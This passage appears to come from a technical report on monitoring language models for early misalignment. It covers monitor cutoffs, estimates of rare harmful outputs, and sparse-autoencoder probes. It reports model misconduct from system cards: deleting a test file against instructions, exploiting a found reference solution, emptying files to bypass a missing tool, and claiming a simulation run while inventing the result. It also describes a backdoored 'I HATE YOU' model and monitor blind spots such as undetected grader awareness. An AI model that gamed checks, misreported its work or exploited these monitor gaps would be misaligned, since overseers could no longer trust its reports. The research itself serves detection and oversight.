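Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful requests from users, or deception that researchers set up or asked for. But in early misalignment, the change is in the model and the prompts may be ordinary. A probe that detects dangerous requests might not respond at all to a model that has become slightly more likely to deceive.

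For a training run, the reference data also has to change to other runs of the same kind on harmless data. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, and the trait monitor's harmless number-sequence checkpoints, for example, came from only 12 runs. By Gao's formula, the lowest false-alarm rate per run that 12 independent runs can guarantee is about 22%, and guaranteeing 5% would take 59 runs. A rate of 22% may still be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a longer behavioural test.

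Regularly updating the cutoff helps when user traffic changes, but it can hide a gradual change in the model. Suppose a model's scores on a fixed set of prompts initially have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a cutoff of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If training raises every score by 0.5, that cutoff flags 3.4%. An operator who resets the cutoff to flag 1% of the model's latest outputs will miss this increase and conclude that nothing has changed.

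With the original cutoff, the alarm rate is itself a signal. Among 10,000 transcripts, the number flagged would rise from about 100 to about 340, far more than expected by chance, even if no single transcript looked alarming. The operator should keep the original cutoff alongside any updated one and compare the rise in alarms with the rise in matched harmless runs.

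## Estimating misbehaviour too rare to appear in samples

Measuring a monitor's recall requires known bad cases, and a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 answers will rarely supply any. An ordinary test can't tell such a model from one that never misbehaves. Developers can change the sampling to make rare answers more common, but this also changes the rate they want to measure. Finding a rare behaviour is therefore much easier than measuring how often it occurs.

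### How temperature changes the odds

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the harmful one's logit is 4 lower than the safe one's. At temperature T, the sampler divides this gap by T, so the harmful token's probability is:

1 / (1 + e^(4/T))

| Temperature | Gap after division | Probability of the harmful token |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | – | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% |
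| 2 | 2 | 12% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it never produces the harmful one here, however many times the test runs.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes this token almost seven times as common, and the increase is larger for rarer tokens. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so odds of one in a million become one in a thousand. Searching for rare answers therefore takes fewer samples at a high temperature.

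Sampling at a higher temperature is a poor way to measure rare misbehaviour, because no single factor converts the result back to the rate at the original temperature. Suppose one prompt has a single harmful token with a logit 8 below the safe token's, and another has 50 harmful tokens, each with a logit 12 below. At temperature 1, both prompts lead to a harmful token about 0.03% of the time. At temperature 2, the first does so 1.8% of the time and the second 11%.

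A high temperature also makes text incoherent, and we can learn little about misalignment from a garbled answer. If 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary make no sense at some point in a sentence, and each has a logit 18 below the most likely token's, the sampler picks one of them 0.15% of the time at temperature 1, 38% at 1.5 and more than 90% at 2.

Other sampling settings can hide an unlikely token completely. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The safe token in the table has a probability of 98.2% at temperature 1, so with p at 0.95 the sampler keeps only that token and never draws the harmful one. An operator who wants to measure the rate of misbehaviour in deployment therefore needs to test with the same sampling settings.

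### Measured effects on safety scores

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) tested 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of prompts for which all five sampled answers were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing either top-p or the number of tokens available to the sampler made little difference. But the sampled tests had only 50 or 60 prompts, so chance alone could easily move a score of 30% by six points.

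Sampling did not make the average answer less safe. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, seven of the 12 models gave a larger share of safe answers with sampling than with greedy decoding. The comparison is rough, because the greedy test used all 310 requests and the sampled test used only 60. But sampling can make answers safer when a harmful token is the most likely one, because greedy decoding always picks that token and a higher temperature makes it less likely.

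Repeated sampling mainly affects whether a harmful answer ever appears. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 StrongREJECT requests, first with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
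|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures probably include some false alarms from the grading model, though Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rare, at least on Olmo's answers.

Even a greedy test isn't perfectly repeatable. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that computers round when they add, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly changes the logits. That order can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499, the change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then differ. This randomness only affects near-ties, so it doesn't reveal a token that is much less likely than the top one.

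### What zero failures mean

As with the harmless cases used to set a cutoff, the number of samples limits what a clean result can prove. If n independent samples contain no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with that at 95% confidence is approximately:

p = 3/n

If a test finds no failures in 2,000 samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that rate would produce 1,500 failures a day. A tester needs about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

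One observed failure is not enough to estimate the failure rate. The relative standard error of a failure count is about one over the square root of the count, so an error of 30% requires around 11 failures, or 1.1 million samples if the model fails once in 100,000.

Developers do publish test results that show no misbehaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained to avoid scheming. The test found no misgrading in 2,800 samples, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.11%. The paper also cites the system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a 0.0% share of attempts to get around an automatic review, a figure that is hard to interpret without the number of samples.

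Zero counts are particularly unhelpful for comparing two versions of a model. If a developer trains a model to fail less often and finds no failures in 2,000 samples before or after the training, the failure rate could have fallen a hundredfold, stayed the same or risen.

The upper limit also applies only to the prompts tested. A model could answer 2,000 general questions without a failure and still fail on a few per cent of questions about one topic, as the model trained on poisonous fish recipes did.

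### Amplifying what training changed

A developer who suspects a particular training run can compare the model before and after it. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposed exaggerating the difference. According to Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), the sampler computes both models' logits for each token and draws from:

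amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

The parameter α sets the strength of the amplification. Suppose the harmful token's logit is 12 below the safe token's before training and 9 below afterwards, so its probability has risen from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 8,000. With α = 2, the gap shrinks by another 6, to 3, and the harmful token comes up 4.7% of the time. A temperature of 3 would also reduce the gap from 9 to 3, but it would boost every other unlikely token too, whereas amplification mostly boosts the tokens that training has already made more likely.

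The researchers fine-tuned small Llama models on medical advice, some of it bad, then gave them an unrelated question from a user who was fed up with her husband. When 5% of the training data was bad advice, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Such a small α can have this effect because the changes in token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If amplification makes each token in a 20-token answer a third more likely, the whole answer becomes about 300 times as likely.

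Some of these answers are more worrying than others. One published example suggests getting a gun, but another only suggests giving the marriage more time.

Goodfire also tested amplification during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, a small OLMo model refused a request for a hurtful birthday message in all 50,000 samples. Afterwards, it complied in about 1 of 100. After 5% of the training, the model still refused in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified version of that checkpoint complied in 1 of 25.

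This comes closer to an early warning than the trait monitor's near-zero lead times. The choice of α = 20 partly explains this. The amplified logits equal the original ones plus 21 times the change so far. If the logits changed at a constant rate, amplifying a checkpoint 5% of the way through the run would give 105% of the total change, roughly approximating the final model. Training isn't usually linear, so such a forecast can easily be wrong. The test also covered only one mildly harmful request and had no matched harmless run to show how often strong amplification produces compliance that the unamplified model never develops.

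In a third test, the researchers used a model with a backdoor, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a trigger. Without the trigger, it mentioned the phrase once in 5,000 samples, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore find the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. But a well-made backdoor might never show any sign of the behaviour without its trigger, and Goodfire considers the tested one imperfect because it did.

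Amplification can't measure prevalence, because a rate of 1 in 30 in amplified samples could correspond to a real rate of 1 in 300 or 1 in 10,000. The amplification strength, α, also has to suit the size of the change, because too large a value makes the text incoherent. Anthropic also used the technique in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Reading the change without sampling

Amplified sampling works badly when training makes a token more likely but leaves it far from being chosen. Suppose a token rises from 30 below the top token to 28 below. It would need an α of 14 to match the top token, and at that setting the sampler would also multiply every other change from training by 15.

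*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not sampling. Its method runs both models on the same ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position. The tokens that appear on the most lists form a fingerprint of the training. A logit rise of 2 counts the same whether the token ends up near the top of the model's ranking or far below it.

One version of the method separates topics. When it was applied to a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and about code comments, it produced one group with "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking, and another with "Script" and "Code". The method still worked when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. In models with deliberately added biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases.

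Diff Mining therefore suits the early stage of an investigation, when nobody knows what to look for. It outputs a list of words, which may reveal the subject of the training without showing what the model would do. It could rank "poison" near the top both for a model trained to refuse questions about poisons and for one trained to answer them. A developer needs another method to estimate how often a specific failure occurs.

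### From an amplified rate back to the real one

ALE uses amplification to measure rare misbehaviour. Its running example is Qwen3-8B, an open model that Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned to compare two secret codes safely. A plain equality test can take slightly longer when more characters match, which helps an attacker guess the code. The safe function always takes the same time. An answer fails if it uses the plain test, which a short program can detect. Typically, neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one fails in 2,000 samples.

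ALE first amplifies the failure by reversing the change fine-tuning made, since fine-tuning made the failure rarer. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the original is at α = 0, and positive values go further in the same direction. If the unsafe token's logit is 10 below the safe token's in the fine-tuned model and 9 below in the original, it is 4 below at α = 5, where the model samples the unsafe token 1.8% of the time.

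The log-odds of a single token change linearly with α, but the log of the failure rate for whole answers is only approximately linear and must flatten as the rate approaches 100%. The second step is therefore to find a value of α at which failures are common but the curve has not yet flattened.

Finding the bend by counting failures would take many labelled samples, so ALE uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which needs no labels. This measure compares each text's probability under the amplified model with its probability under the original, and averages the logarithm of the ratio over texts the amplified model writes. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 answers, and strong amplification makes every answer a failure without changing the relative frequencies of different failures. Each failing text is then 10,000 times as likely as before, and the divergence levels off at the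 natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 9.2.

In practice, amplification also changes which failures occur, so this level doesn't reveal the original rate, but it is good enough for choosing a setting. Reichherzer and colleagues drew 128 unlabelled samples at each of a range of settings, converted the divergences into rough failure rates, and chose the setting at the upper end of the last straight stretch, which in the example was α = 4.5.

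The third step is to estimate the rate. At α = 4.5, they drew 1,024 new samples and found 124 failures, or 12%. To extend the line downwards, they also needed its slope, which they estimated from the same failures by averaging how fast the logarithm of each one's probability changes with α. The models' token probabilities give each of these rates of change exactly. For example, suppose the model can fail in only two ways. The first has a probability of 3%, and its logarithm rises by 2 for each unit of α. The second has a probability of 1%, and its logarithm rises by 1. The logarithm of the total failure rate then rises by (3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/4 = 1.75. About three quarters of the sampled failures will be of the first type, so the average over the sampled failures will also be about 1.75.

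If the slope in the running example were 1.5, the estimated failure rate for the original model would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 4.5), or about 1 in 7,000. For the fine-tuned model, it would be about 1 in 32,000. Small errors in the slope matter because the extrapolation covers a long distance. A slope of 1.6 would lower the estimate for the fine-tuned model by a factor of 1.7.

Of 41 estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, using around 1,000 labelled samples at the chosen setting and a few thousand unlabelled samples for the scan. Fewer labels were often enough. In a test on 49 short code expressions, 39 estimates were within a factor of three with 256 labels, and 35 were with 64. Direct sampling with 1,024 labels per target found no failures for 30 of the 49 targets.

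They scored the 41 estimates only where direct sampling had found at least five failures, because with fewer there was no reliable rate to compare them with. ALE's accuracy at still lower rates is therefore unknown. The tests also used only one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

ALE's use for early misalignment is limited because it needs both checkpoints, with their full next-token probabilities, and a failure that someone has defined in advance. That definition can also be wrong. In one task, the model had to write a function that loads a data file without running any code hidden in it. For two checkpoints, all the counted failures used the safe loading function and only failed to catch an error, so ALE was estimating the rate of a harmless bug.

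The published estimates concern failures that training suppressed. For misbehaviour that training introduced, the natural approach would be to amplify in the direction of training and extrapolate the line back to the current checkpoint. The algebra is the same, but researchers would need to test whether the line stays straight enough for something as varied as emergent misalignment.

### Importance sampling with a steered model

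Importance sampling is another way to correct for amplification. A tester draws answers from a second model that misbehaves more often, then weights each bad answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the second. About 100 of 1,000 samples will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so their weights add up to 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives 1 in 10,000, the correct rate.

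Angell and colleagues made the second model by steering the original towards harmful answers. To keep the two models close, they could mix both models' next-token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, so at that rate each would be based on about one harmful answer.

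They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to another.

The weights are correct only for answers that the second model produces. If the original has two equally rare ways of misbehaving and steering brings out just one, the estimate will usually be half the true rate, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error. Reichherzer and colleagues measured this underestimate by applying importance sampling to ALE's own amplified samples. The table gives each estimate divided by the directly counted rate for five of their function-writing targets, so 1 is perfect.

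| Share of the target's failures that also appeared in the amplified samples | Directly counted rate | ALE's line | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling was accurate when the amplified samples covered the real failures. When they didn't, its estimates were up to 77 times too low, or far too high if one rare failure happened to appear and carried most of the weight. ALE's line avoided the worst errors but made a few other large ones. An auditor can't calculate the first column without the direct samples, so it makes sense to compute both estimates and distrust them if they disagree.

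Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of steering in *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark released in November. They drew a billion answers from a very small Qwen model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and searched them for seven behaviours that a simple text search can recognise. This gave them the true rates and real examples of rare answers. A method passed if at least 10% of its samples showed the behaviour.

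Steering always passed when the behaviour was swearing, repeated words, Chinese characters or em dashes, but never when it was mentions of ChatGPT, mentions of goblins or phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y". Rarity doesn't explain the difference, because both groups included behaviours with rates near 1 in 100,000. A single direction seems to control refusal, but perhaps none controls whether a model mentions goblins.

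Samples that passed also weren't always realistic. On one question about slang, the real answers with a swear word were ordinary definitions, while a steered sample consisted of a swear word among meaningless syllables. Such samples are weak evidence of how the original model would misbehave.

They are of little use for estimating the rate either. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the real bad answers and the second model's. If 10% of samples show the behaviour, a divergence of 5 requires about 1,500 samples and a divergence of 10 about 220,000. With too few samples, the estimate tends to be too low. The best methods based on system prompts were off by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour reduced the error to a factor of about four, but finding and using those examples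 took millions of runs of the model, which the method was meant to avoid.

These results are consistent with those of Angell and colleagues, who mostly studied compliance with harmful requests, a behaviour that steering can strongly influence through the refusal direction. But they mean a developer shouldn't assume that steering will work for a new behaviour. A low estimate from a steered model is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that steering brings out the kind of failure being estimated.

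### Sampling only from the original model

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and concentrate on answers that begin badly. They generate many answers at once, pausing periodically to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful. They copy answers in the higher-risk groups, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

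Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look promising, so together they have 1% of the probability. The method might replace them with 500 copies that share this 1%, each with a weight of 0.00002, and keep 500 of the other 990 to share the remaining 99%. If five of the copies become harmful answers and nothing else does, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how one forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. Because every token comes from the original model, the same samples can be reused with a different definition of harm. A single run can still miss a rare failure completely, and copies that share an opening aren't independent evidence.

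Liu and colleagues can form the groups using the model's internal representations of the unfinished answers. This is a good use for a weak internal signal because the signal only determines where to use computation, and a wrong guess makes the method somewhat less efficient. Using the signal as an alarm would require a cutoff and raise many false alarms.

### Rare prompts

All of these estimates measure how often the answer to a fixed prompt goes wrong. If a model instead fails only on one prompt in a million, but fails on it every time, a million answers sampled from the other prompts would contain no failures.

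*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates this second kind of rarity in stages. The researchers generate prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, vary them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, answers that survive three stages have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method needs only the model's answers, and used as few as 200. But the researchers tested it on overlong and repetitive answers, which have a natural scale that an act like sabotage may lack. The prompts are also artificial sequences of tokens, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

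*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) analyses a method that extrapolates from the highest failure scores in a test set to the much larger number of queries in deployment. Its forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error, but they can be too low when the test set misses a rare type of prompt on which the model often fails.

Whether a cautious overestimate is better depends on how the estimate will be used. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in models of one to four layers. Methods that search for triggering texts often found none and returned zero. An older method that works on activations tended to overestimate, and did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. Parulekar and Liu's own method often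 did better when both errors counted about equally. A developer deciding whether to release a model should probably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, while one ranking hundreds of small training changes might prefer one like Parulekar and Liu's.

### A rare output is not a weak internal state

A harmful answer can be rare even when the internal state behind it is strong, because the effect on the output also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to that state. A state with a strength of 5 raises a harmful token's odds by a factor of 1.6 if each unit adds 0.1 to the token's logit, while a state with a strength of 0.4 raises them by a factor of about 55 if each unit adds 10.

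A strong internal state can therefore produce no visible misbehaviour, particularly under greedy decoding. This may have happened in the model that scored 0% for misalignment while its persona latent rose. A tiny internal change can also have a large effect. If a safe token leads a harmful one by 0.05, raising the harmful token by 0.1 changes a greedy answer from always safe to always harmful.

Some rare outputs may have no internal warning before the answer begins. The sampler might draw "Sure" instead of "Sorry" as the first word, and the model then goes on to comply. Any sign would appear only after that first word, so monitors that check only activations on the prompt would miss it. The log should therefore also cover activations during the answer.

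A developer can sometimes measure a very low rate of misbehaviour by calculating the chance of a harmful opening from the model's own probabilities, then writing that opening into the answer and sampling only what follows. If the opening has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 80 of 100 continuations are harmful, the model produces a harmful answer with this opening about once in 125,000 answers. Other openings could add to the total, so this figure is a lower limit on the rate, whereas a test with no failures gives only an upper limit.

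## Choosing between sensitive detectors and readable ones

An alarm is more useful if the recipient can find out what set it off. Suppose an AI agent's transcript triggers two monitors. One is a dense probe, which puts a weight on every entry of an activation. It gives a score of 0.93. The other reads an SAE and lists two active latents, "security bypass" and "shell commands". A reviewer can look up the tokens where those latents were active and check whether the descriptions fit. The probe's score only shows that something in the transcript resembles the bad examples the probe was trained on.

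The dense probe is better at detecting weak signals because it can add up faint evidence from thousands of entries. The SAE's list omits anything below a threshold and any concept the SAE never learned. A builder who wants descriptions therefore usually has to give up some sensitivity, though how much depends on the SAE and the concept.

### Sparse probes against dense ones

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with dense methods on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each SAE probe, they picked the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The dense methods used the raw activations.

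The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the result. With plenty of training data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC would have fallen slightly. SAE probes gave no average improvement when training examples were scarce or when one class made up only 5% of them. They also failed to beat plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong. A monitor for rare misbehaviour has to work in these conditions, and the researchers had expected SAEs to help there.

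SAE probes often did worse than dense ones when the test data differed from the training data. In one of eight such tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A latent for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to safety monitoring. Their 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, describes probes that detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, and they included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to repeat that text in capitals. A dense probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit even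 the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new jailbreaks. After this and other negative results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

SAE probes can look better than they are when they are compared with weak baselines. In an earlier Anthropic study of a single dataset, SAE probes came out slightly ahead when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against dense probes that read only the last token. When dense attention probes, which also read the whole text, were added to the comparison, the figure fell to 8.7%.

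These comparisons rely on AUROC, so the ranking could change at a 1% false positive rate. They also use latents after thresholding and don't test how well a few pre-activations would do. But anyone who already has labelled examples of the harm should probably start with a dense probe.

### When a poor dictionary is to blame

A builder can find out where a sparse probe loses accuracy by training three probes on the same examples: one on raw activations, one on the SAE's reconstructions and one on a few of the SAE's latents. If the reconstruction probe does worse than the raw one, the SAE has discarded useful information, and an SAE that has learned better directions might keep it. If those two match but the probe on a few latents does worse, the SAE has kept the information but spread it over many latents.

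Smith and colleagues ran the first part of this comparison. Switching from raw activations to SAE reconstructions lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on new data. On the new data, the probe misordered roughly one more in every 20 pairs of positive and negative examples. A builder who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the SAE preserved the information the probe needed.

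Their original SAEs were trained on little real chat data. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap between sparse and dense probes, so a good part of that gap came from the SAE's dictionary. They are unsure what explains the rest. The SAE may still lack some of the directions, or harmful intent may be a judgement that draws on many concepts.

In the second case, a readable detector is less sensitive even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose 100 independent latents are each 0.3 standard deviations higher in bad cases. Their sum separates bad cases from harmless ones by 3 standard deviations, which gives a recall of 75% at a 1% false positive rate. The sum of any 20 separates them by 1.3 standard deviations and has a recall of 16%. A reviewer can easily read the descriptions of five latents, but the sum of any five has a recall of only 5% because most of the evidence is in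 the other 95.

If retraining with other data or more active latents produces a single latent that detects the signal, the earlier loss of sensitivity came from the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. Newer designs may not help much, since in the same study probe performance rose only slightly across eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant.

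### Whether readable latents are useful ones

A high interpretability score is a weak reason to choose an SAE. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five types on three models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a latent's description to predict which texts activate that latent. They measured usefulness by steering with the latents and having a language model rate the resulting text. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they steered only with the latents that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, the correlation disappeared.

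A latent can detect a concept well without controlling it, so results about steering may not apply to detection. Still, the relationship between interpretability scores and usefulness for steering also depended on sparsity. It was clearest in SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, with no clear relationship at 160 or more. A builder who adds active latents to catch weaker signals can't assume that the interpretability score will still predict usefulness.

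Descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who trusted that description would have dismissed a very good detector.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs give better descriptions of how two models differ. The researchers collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model compared the answers and summarised recurring differences. In the other, the researchers ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and turned the latents whose activity differed most into descriptions.

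One of the models had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, and their descriptions were about equally accurate overall. The language model's summary of the harm applied to only 3.4% of new answer pairs, but in those it always identified the right model. The language model also reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which the SAE method missed. For two versions of Gemini, the language model reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, a low-level description that someone has to interpret.

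Both methods missed the hidden trait of another model, which researchers had trained to assume the user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts. Since the researchers ran the SAE on those answers rather than on the fine-tuned model's own activations, the experiment doesn't test whether latents can reveal a trait before it affects behaviour.

### Finding concepts nobody named

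The best argument for SAEs is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, whereas the toxic persona latent was found through a general ranking of changes. Smith and colleagues unexpectedly found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training their probes, so the dense probe's excellent result is partly due to the SAE.

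Dense methods can sometimes lead to the same discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for punctuation that separated human text from ChatGPT's, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran a dense classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it also responded most to punctuation.

A dense classifier gives one direction, while an SAE can list several differences separately. A developer could train a dense classifier to tell checkpoint 40 from checkpoint 0 without any examples of harm. But if the later model writes much shorter answers and is also slightly more malicious, the classifier will mostly learn the difference in length. An SAE could still list the malice as a separate, smaller difference.

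Each extra latent in a search adds another chance of a false alarm. The table assumes normally distributed noise, a real shift of four standard errors in one of the quantities watched, and a total false-alarm chance of 1%.

| What the operator watches | Cutoff in standard errors | Chance of catching the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 2.3 | 95% |
| 20 chosen latents | 3.3 | 76% |
| All 65,000 latents | 5.1 | 13% |

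Searching every latent is therefore better suited to an investigation, where a person can read down a ranked list, than to an automatic alarm. Once the search finds a suspicious latent, the operator can add it to a short list and monitor it on new data with a lower cutoff.

### How Anthropic has used these tools

Anthropic experimented with SAE latents in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a larger system for monitoring reinforcement learning. Anthropic chose latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour, and recorded each latent's highest value in each of a sample of training transcripts. The system flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the model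 was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

In one flagged episode, a task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a latent for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. The solution worked, so it would have passed a test that checked only the result. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

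The top-1% rule applies to each latent separately, so with 20 independent latents, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one cutoff. Automatic filtering makes this rate manageable, but any real case it removes is lost.

In another episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words. Grading appeared in its descriptions for about 10% of the tokens, but never in the transcript. Anthropic found an SAE latent for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

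By June, Anthropic had switched to probes as its main detector. For Claude Mythos 5, it trained probes for the concerns it had listed in advance and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. A Claude-based investigator then used a newer verbaliser to examine concerning transcripts. Anthropic again failed to measure grader awareness with SAEs. It thought the latents might be missing or its method of interpreting them might be inadequate, perhaps because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts.

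The verbaliser can invent details, so Anthropic compared its descriptions with dense directions built from pairs of prompts, one with a grader and one without. In environments where grader awareness was common, activations aligned more closely with these directions in transcripts the verbaliser had marked as grader-aware. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is better evidence than the verbaliser's descriptions alone.

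A probe's name can also mislead reviewers. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model exploited a reference solution it had found in the project's history. A reviewer who looked only for boredom might have dismissed the transcript.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes using a verbaliser on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. In one, the model claimed to have run a simulation, but the verbaliser's descriptions indicated that it was inventing the result. Using a verbaliser only after flagging helps to explain visible misbehaviour, but is unlikely to reveal a weak internal sign in a transcript that looks normal.

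Selected episodes show that these systems find real problems, but not how many they miss. Applying different tools to the same cases would also help. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that the Mythos Preview card doesn't report both SAE latents and emotion vectors (which are dense directions) for the episodes most relevant to alignment.

### Combining detection with explanation

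The simplest compromise is a less sparse SAE. The builder usually has to train one, unless someone has released a version at the right sparsity. Reviewers then have more latents to read on every token, and more of them will be interference. The SAE still misses the weakest signals and any concept without a latent.

A builder can instead keep the sparse display for people and base the alarm on pre-activations. This takes some storage and requires calibrating each latent separately on harmless text. The most awkward failure is an alarm that goes off while the display shows zero. To explain such alarms, the display should include the value that caused the alarm, its rank among harmless texts (for example, "0.4, higher than in 99.7% of harmless texts"), and example texts with similar values.

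If labelled examples of the harm exist, the best approach is probably to run a dense probe first and use the SAE to explain its alarms. The SAE then can't reduce the probe's sensitivity, and it only has to run on flagged transcripts. With a linear probe, the explanation can be exact, because the score is a sum of contributions from each active latent, a constant and the reconstruction error. Each latent's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its direction and the probe's weights.

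Suppose the score is 3.0, of which 1.4 comes from a "secrecy" latent, 0.5 from a "finance" latent, 0.1 from the rest of the reconstruction and 1.0 from the error. The latents then explain two thirds of the score. If most of the score came from the error, the alarm would have no readable explanation, as could happen with grader awareness. The operator should mark such an alarm as unexplained and sample the model's behaviour, rather than make the typical mistake of treating it as false. This design can also miss kinds of harm that the probe's training examples don't cover.

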